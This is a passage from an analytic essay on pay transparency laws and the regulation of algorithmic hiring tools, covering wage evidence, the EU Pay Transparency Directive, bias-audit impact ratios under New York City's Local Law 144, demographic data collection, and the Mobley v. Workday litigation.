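| Median offers to other candidates | Hired.com, a job site for engineers | Offers to women rose 2.6%, closing the gap on the site |

Raises become more expensive for employers when workers know what their colleagues earn, whereas information about pay at other employers helps people find better-paid jobs and makes employers compete for workers. The favourable results in the table are weaker evidence than the unfavourable ones. Wages in Slovakia might have risen without the law, but they rose most in occupations whose advertisements had seldom mentioned pay, which suggests that the law contributed. The Colorado figure is for advertised pay, which may differ from what people receive. Only the Hired.com result is specifically about women, and a law that raises everyone's pay by 3% makes women better off without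 narrowing the pay gap.

Cullen also discusses what happens when employees learn what their superiors earn. Staff at a large bank underestimated their managers' pay by 14% on average, and worked longer hours when they learned it was higher than they had thought. When staff in Sierra Leone's health ministry learned that promotion brought a steep raise, they made more home visits if they believed promotion was based on merit, and fewer if they didn't. So a published pay scale may discourage women who think their employer won't promote them.

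The evidence on women's pay is more favorable for salary history bans. Hansen and McNichols (2020), in *Information and the Persistence of the Gender Wage Gap*, compared states with early bans, including California, to states without them and found that the gap narrowed. *US Salary History Bans* (2022) reports that it narrowed mainly because women earned more. It also reports that people's current earnings became less closely linked to their future earnings, especially if they changed jobs, as Lobel would expect. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2024), in *Perpetuating wage inequality*, also examine how the bans affect whether employers bargain over pay or post a wage. An employer that posts wages puts less weight on how well an applicant negotiates.

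But applicants can still volunteer their salary history when employers are banned from asking for it. In a survey by Cowgill and co-authors, 28% of workers did so even where employers couldn't ask, and another 47% said they would if enough other candidates did. Men volunteered more than women. If well-paid applicants disclose their pay, employers may assume that those who don't earn little, and the ban gradually stops working. A 2018 survey by the salary website PayScale, which Lobel cites, also suggests that silence may count against women. Women who refused to disclose when asked got offers 1.8% less often than women who disclosed, while men who refused got offers 1.2% more often than men who disclosed. The survey can't show that refusing caused these differences.

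Evidence is mixed on whether voluntary disclosure of salary history is rising or falling. *US Salary History Bans* found that it fell after the bans, by 2 percentage points more among women than among men. Cowgill and co-authors found that unprompted disclosure rose by 6 to 8 percentage points over a year and a half, in a sample that included places without bans.

In *Open the Books!*, Bigley (2025) begins a friendly criticism of Lobel and the transparency laws with the fall in overall wages. Bigley agrees with Lobel that the laws mark an important shift from litigation to governance, and thinks they have made admirable progress on gender and racial gaps. But besides equal pay for equal work, the law of work also aims to give workers as a whole a fair share of what the company earns. Bigley fears that current transparency laws may undermine this second aim by discouraging raises and helping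 employers collude to hold wages down.

The evidence on collusion is more reassuring than Bigley's argument. Cullen describes a large payroll company that gave its clients detailed figures on what other employers paid. Pay for new hires became more uniform, but wages rose by 1% to 2% overall and by more than 6% in low-skilled jobs. Employers with few competitors might behave differently.

Bigley proposes making companies regularly disclose their profits, revenues, costs and productivity as well as pay. Workers could then check an employer's claim that it can't afford a raise. This would help with part of the problem Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson describe, that workers don't know how much their labor is worth to the company. But a raise for one person could still mean raises for ten. Bigley seems to see this, and wants the law to make it easier for workers to unionize so they can ask for the ten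 raises together.

### The law in late 2026

In the United States, most action on pay transparency is at the state level. By 2023, about 20 states protected workers who discuss pay, and Colorado, California and Washington required pay ranges in job advertisements. In 2017, the first Trump administration halted a federal plan to collect pay data, and in January 2025 federal officials withdrew a proposal to make government contractors advertise pay ranges.

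California also collects pay data from employers. From 2027 it will sort jobs into 23 categories instead of 10, and penalties for failing to report will be mandatory, at up to $100 per employee the first time and $200 after that, according to *An Employer's Guide to Pay Equity Compliance as State Rules Evolve* by the law firm Fisher Phillips. Illinois requires a record for each employee and a statement that the company complies with the state's pay equity rules. Unlike Massachusetts, Illinois does not protect employers from lawsuits in return for their equal pay certificate.

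Colorado has taken a small step toward pay transparency by requiring ride-hailing companies, since February 2025, to tell drivers what the passenger paid as well as what the driver gets. Many pay laws don't cover these drivers because they usually work as contractors.

The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive goes further, but most of the 27 member states were late to implement it. They had until June 7, 2026 to pass national laws. By November 20, six had their main laws in force: Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovakia and Spain, according to Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker* (2026). Finland had adopted a law that was not yet in force. Germany and Hungary had not published a bill, and Sweden's government had said it did not intend to introduce one and wanted the EU to reopen the directive. Davies (2026) reports in *Gender Pay Transparency Directive* that the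 European Commission said in July it remained committed to enforcement.

The directive combines all three changes Lobel describes. Employers must tell applicants the starting pay or range, and may not ask about their past pay. Workers can request the average pay of men and women who do the same work or work of equal value. Companies with at least 100 workers must eventually report their pay gaps. If a gap within a category of workers is 5% or more, and the company can't justify it and hasn't fixed it within six months, the company must investigate.

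Cullen's findings suggest that these duties may have opposite effects on wages. The right to know colleagues' average pay could hold wages down, though probably less in countries where unions negotiate most wages. The rule on starting pay could raise them, but the gains in Slovakia followed a law that required pay to be stated in the job advertisement, while the directive lets employers disclose it privately before an interview. Italy and Spain have chosen the stricter rule, which requires pay in the advertisement.

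Lithuania comes closest to the continuous checking that Lobel wants. From February 2027, employers there will send the government payroll data on each employee every month, and the social insurance authority, rather than employers, will calculate the pay gaps.

The invented company has 200 workers, so it would have to file its first report under the directive in 2027 and another every three years. It would report an overall gap of 12.25%. But if the company treated its two grades as its categories of workers, the gap in each would be 2.5%, well under the 5% that leads to an investigation. The company would have to tell its staff how it decides on pay and pay progression, but gaps of this size would not oblige it to examine why so few of the women are senior.

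## Audits, data collection and the law on hiring tools

Vendors say their hiring tools reduce bias, and Lobel wants someone other than the vendor to check. *The Law of AI for Good* proposes that government agencies test, approve and monitor these tools and help employers choose the best ones. An agency could run formal trials of a tool, or let a company try it on a small scale under supervision. Outsiders could earn rewards for finding discrimination in a tool, much as hackers do for finding security holes. Employers would audit their own results continuously instead of once a year.

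### How a bias audit works

A bias audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 60 of the men and 36 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 18%. Auditors divide the lower rate by the higher to get the impact ratio, which here is 0.6. This is below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb used in US enforcement. The tool would have had to pass 48 women to reach 0.8.

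If the tool were equally likely to pass men and women, a gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in 200. The same ratio is much weaker evidence of a real difference in a small sample. If the tool passed 5 of 20 men and 3 of 20 women, the ratio would also be 0.6, but passing one more woman would raise it to 0.8.

The ratio doesn't show why fewer women pass. The tool may penalize something irrelevant, or more of the men may have a skill the job requires. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove fairness either, since the women who applied may have been better qualified. The ratio also leaves out people who never applied and what recruiters do with those who pass.

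It also leaves out how human managers compare, a serious omission by Lobel's standard. If the employer's managers used to pass 30% of the men and 12% of the women, their ratio was 0.4, so the tool is an improvement even though it fails the four-fifths rule. If the managers' ratio was 0.95, a tool that scores 0.85 satisfies the rule but widens the gap. To make Lobel's comparison, an auditor would need the managers' past figures or a trial in which managers and software assess the same applicants.

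### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that the tool is being used. But the law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

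Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for these summaries over about 18 months and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. That doesn't prove widespread lawbreaking, because the law doesn't cover all such software and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether it covers theirs. Wright and colleagues had earlier called this situation "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell a violation from an exemption.

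In 16% of the audit reports, the auditors used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in some cases the test data were scores from a random number generator. Employers may also rely on results pooled from other companies and jobs, even if none of the data is their own. Pooling hid the disparities in particular jobs at pymetrics.

Even so, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The true figure could be higher, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose an audit reports that 60 of 200 men and 54 of 200 women passed, a ratio of 0.9, but another 40 applicants didn't state their sex. If those 40 were all women, the women's pass rate would be 22.5% if the tool rejected them all, which lowers the ratio to 0.75, or 39% if it passed them all, which is higher than the men's 30%.

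Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that reported the number of missing people, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the missing people are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that these people were divided among groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

Audits of tools that give scores instead of a pass or fail have another problem. The auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Half the men and half the women could score above the median, a perfect ratio of 1, while 36 of the top 40 applicants are men. If the employer interviews only the top 40, the audit misses the disparity in who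 gets an interview. Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, a company that conducts these audits.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate compliance reviews and problems in how officials handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). This is a bad sign for Lobel's argument, but the city tried only a weak version of what she proposes. Lobel favors standard documents that show how a model performs for each group, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend a standard format and a public archive of all audits.

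### Collecting data on protected characteristics

An auditor can't calculate a ratio for women without knowing which applicants are women. Lobel therefore objects to the principle of data minimization, under which organizations should collect no more personal data than they need. She wants the law to also recognize a right to complete data, which she calls "data maximization". A model trained on few examples of a group tends to make worse predictions about that group. She complains that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lists possible harms from collecting data but none from failing to collect it.

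In *The Transparency Machine*, Gillis notes, for example, that US law limits how far lenders other than mortgage lenders can collect data on protected characteristics, which makes it hard to monitor whether their loans have a disparate impact. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argues that removing protected traits from models can also make bias harder to detect, according to *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination*, The Regulatory Review's summary of her recent article.

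Lobel overstates the legal obstacles to collecting demographic data in employment. She writes that many statutes make it unlawful to ask about race or gender, but federal rules already require many employers to report the race and sex of their workforce, as Yunsieg Kim (Hofstra University) and Eisler point out in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026). The bigger gap is in data on rejected applicants.

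Privacy advocates worry that organizations will misuse the data they collect, and that vulnerable people will suffer most. The worry is more serious when the data records what people say at work. One of Lobel's examples is software that scans workplace messages for harassment. It might reveal a pattern that victims are afraid to report, but it also scans everyone else's messages, including those about illness or joining a union.

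Most of the messages that harassment-detection software flags may be innocent. Suppose staff send a million messages, 200 of which are harassing, and the software catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 180 harassing messages and about 5,000 innocent ones, and someone in management would have to read them all.

Lobel replies that privacy has often protected the powerful, for example by hiding abuse in the home. She borrows an image of surveillance cameras as "a friendly eye in the sky", provided there is democratic trust. But employees don't elect their employer, and they can't easily refuse to use the company's messaging system. Her argument is much stronger for demographic data. Applicants can state their race and sex on a form that goes to an auditor and not to the recruiter, which is far less intrusive than reading employees' messages. But if answering is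 voluntary, many applicants won't, and the auditor will have the same problem of missing data as in New York.

### A right to an automated decision

Many laws and proposals on AI require a human in the loop, someone who reviews the software's decision or makes the final one. In *The Law of AI for Good*, Lobel argues that the law should forbid human intervention where it would bring back the error and bias that automation had removed. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) describes a right to demand AI, and a duty to deploy it, when it outperforms people. Her model is aviation, where planes may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they have accurate instruments and are on autopilot.

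It is unclear how far she would apply this to hiring. *Automation Rights* includes pay equity software, but not hiring software, among the areas where she believes the law should require automation. It mentions hiring only as an example of the opposite trend, citing a 2023 New York bill that would have required a human to make the final decision. But she also argues that Title VII may require employers to use better ways of finding barriers, which suggests a duty to automate hiring if a tool proves more inclusive.

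It would be premature to impose one. Employers don't agree on what makes a good hire, whereas aviation regulators can agree on what a crash is. The best experimental evidence for hiring software, Cowgill's, comes from one job at one company.

The case for keeping a person involved is that software may misjudge an unusual applicant, such as someone with a long gap in employment because of illness, and that a rejected applicant should be able to ask someone for a reason. The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions that are wholly automated. But a person's involvement doesn't guarantee a better decision. Lobel cites Crootof, Kaminski and Price's warning that systems that combine people and software can have the worst features of each, and Gillis calls the human in the loop in the EU's draft rules a "would-be panacea".

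Cowgill's experiment supports these doubts, since recruiters often deferred to the model when they knew its recommendation and turned away many good candidates when they didn't. An employer could let recruiters advance applicants whom the software rejects but not reject those it approves, though an auditor would then need to check which rejected applicants the recruiters advance.

Lobel also opposes a general right to know when AI has made a decision, because she thinks disclosure can encourage irrational distrust. This is hard to reconcile with her emphasis on checking hiring tools, since applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to ask for an audit or consult a lawyer.

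### Correcting a model without breaking the law

An employer that finds a disparity may need to use protected characteristics to fix it, and could then face a claim of disparate treatment. The legal risk depends largely on how it uses them. If it uses sex only to find and remove a faulty feature, such as the word "women's", the resulting model applies the same rule to everyone, so it would be odd to call the change discrimination against men.

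Adding points to every woman's score is different, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting employment test scores, or setting different cutoffs, by race or sex.

An employer could also train several models that are about equally accurate and choose the one with the smallest gap. Title VII gives this some support, because a plaintiff can win a disparate impact case by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. But in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because of its racial results. The firefighters had already taken the exam, and some stood to be promoted. An employer that compares models before anyone applies takes no result away from anyone, so it has a better case than the city did, though it could still lose.

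Lobel says that "affirmative action" may be "the wrong term for the wrong question". In her view, an employer that corrects a biased model is removing a barrier that the law already requires it to remove. Bornstein also supports taking race and gender into account to interpret data more fairly. She has proposed that employers should be liable for disparate treatment if they recklessly fail to account for implicit bias, for example by ignoring algorithmic tools that could help. This would give some legal force to Lobel's duty to automate.

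Gillis is more concerned with making explicit how much accuracy to give up for a smaller disparity. Someone who designs a lending model has to decide this, but a human lender may never have to state it.

Kim and Eisler warn that courts may limit these corrections. They point to the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions and its 2026 voting rights decision in *Louisiana v. Callais*. Both concern the Equal Protection Clause, which binds governments, but statutes also restrict private employers' use of race. Better detection could therefore increase pressure for remedies that the courts won't allow. Lobel's argument is persuasive when an employer removes an irrelevant feature from a model, but weaker when the employer chooses the result for each group.

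### Suing over a hiring tool

Pauline Kim doubts that existing discrimination law is adequate for algorithms. Disparate treatment law focuses on motive, which software doesn't have, and workers who want to prove disparate impact usually can't get the data. She favors audits and disclosure to prevent harm, but thinks lawsuits remain necessary because an audit doesn't compensate anyone.

Kim and Eisler argue that disparate impact law is better suited to algorithmic decisions than to human ones. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women couldn't sue as a group over pay and promotion because thousands of managers had made the decisions in their own ways. An algorithm applies one set of criteria, and an expert can run it again with different inputs. Kim and Eisler attribute the lack of successful cases to a lack of information. They propose testing the software with fictitious applicants,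 requiring employers to report outcomes by group, and giving regulators a right to see overall results. They note that neither California's rules on risk assessment nor the EU AI Act requires regular reports of this kind.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is testing both views. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. One rejection came in less than an hour. In July 2024, the court allowed disparate impact claims against Workday on the theory that a vendor can be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025, it gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group claim for age discrimination and described Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy". In June 2026, it let claims under California law proceed because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out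 Of AI Bias Suit*.

The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked it to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject wider class claims about race, sex, age and disability that could cover millions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the hearing is on March 9, 2027.

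Workday disputes that there is one policy. It says that two companies built the three features at issue, using different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. If so, Kim and Eisler draw too sharp a contrast with Wal-Mart's managers. Workday also says that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. Having a person make the decision can help a vendor avoid responsibility, even if that person mostly follows the software.

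The age claim has a more basic problem. According to Workday, the data it handed over doesn't include applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age. Nobody can calculate an impact ratio for older applicants without knowing which applicants are older. This supports Lobel's view that missing data hides discrimination, but it also shows that the digital paper trail she praises may not contain what an auditor needs.

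Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and at nearly 500 that hadn't. Comparing employers with and without the software is close to the test Lobel wants. But most applicants fail at most employers with or without it, so it would be useful to compare selection rates for each group of applicants instead.

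### State and federal enforcement

Illinois has gone further than New York City. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since January 1, 2026, the state's Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice about their use of AI in employment decisions and has banned them from using it to discriminate. The ban covers AI that has the "effect" of discrimination, so a worker doesn't have to show that the employer intended to discriminate.

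The federal government has moved in the other direction. Kim and Eisler report that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote a memo, dated June 9, 2026, on whether disparate impact liability under Title VII is constitutional. In it, the office indicated that the Trump administration would no longer pursue disparate impact claims. A later administration could reverse this, and the memo doesn't stop private plaintiffs like Mobley from suing. But Lobel's plan relies on public agencies to find discrimination that individual applicants can't see.

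In 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup over software that automatically rejected applicants because of their age. The agency could still bring that case, because rejecting people for their age is disparate treatment. But bias that a model picks up from its training data is usually disparate impact, which federal officials would leave to private lawsuits and the states under current policy.
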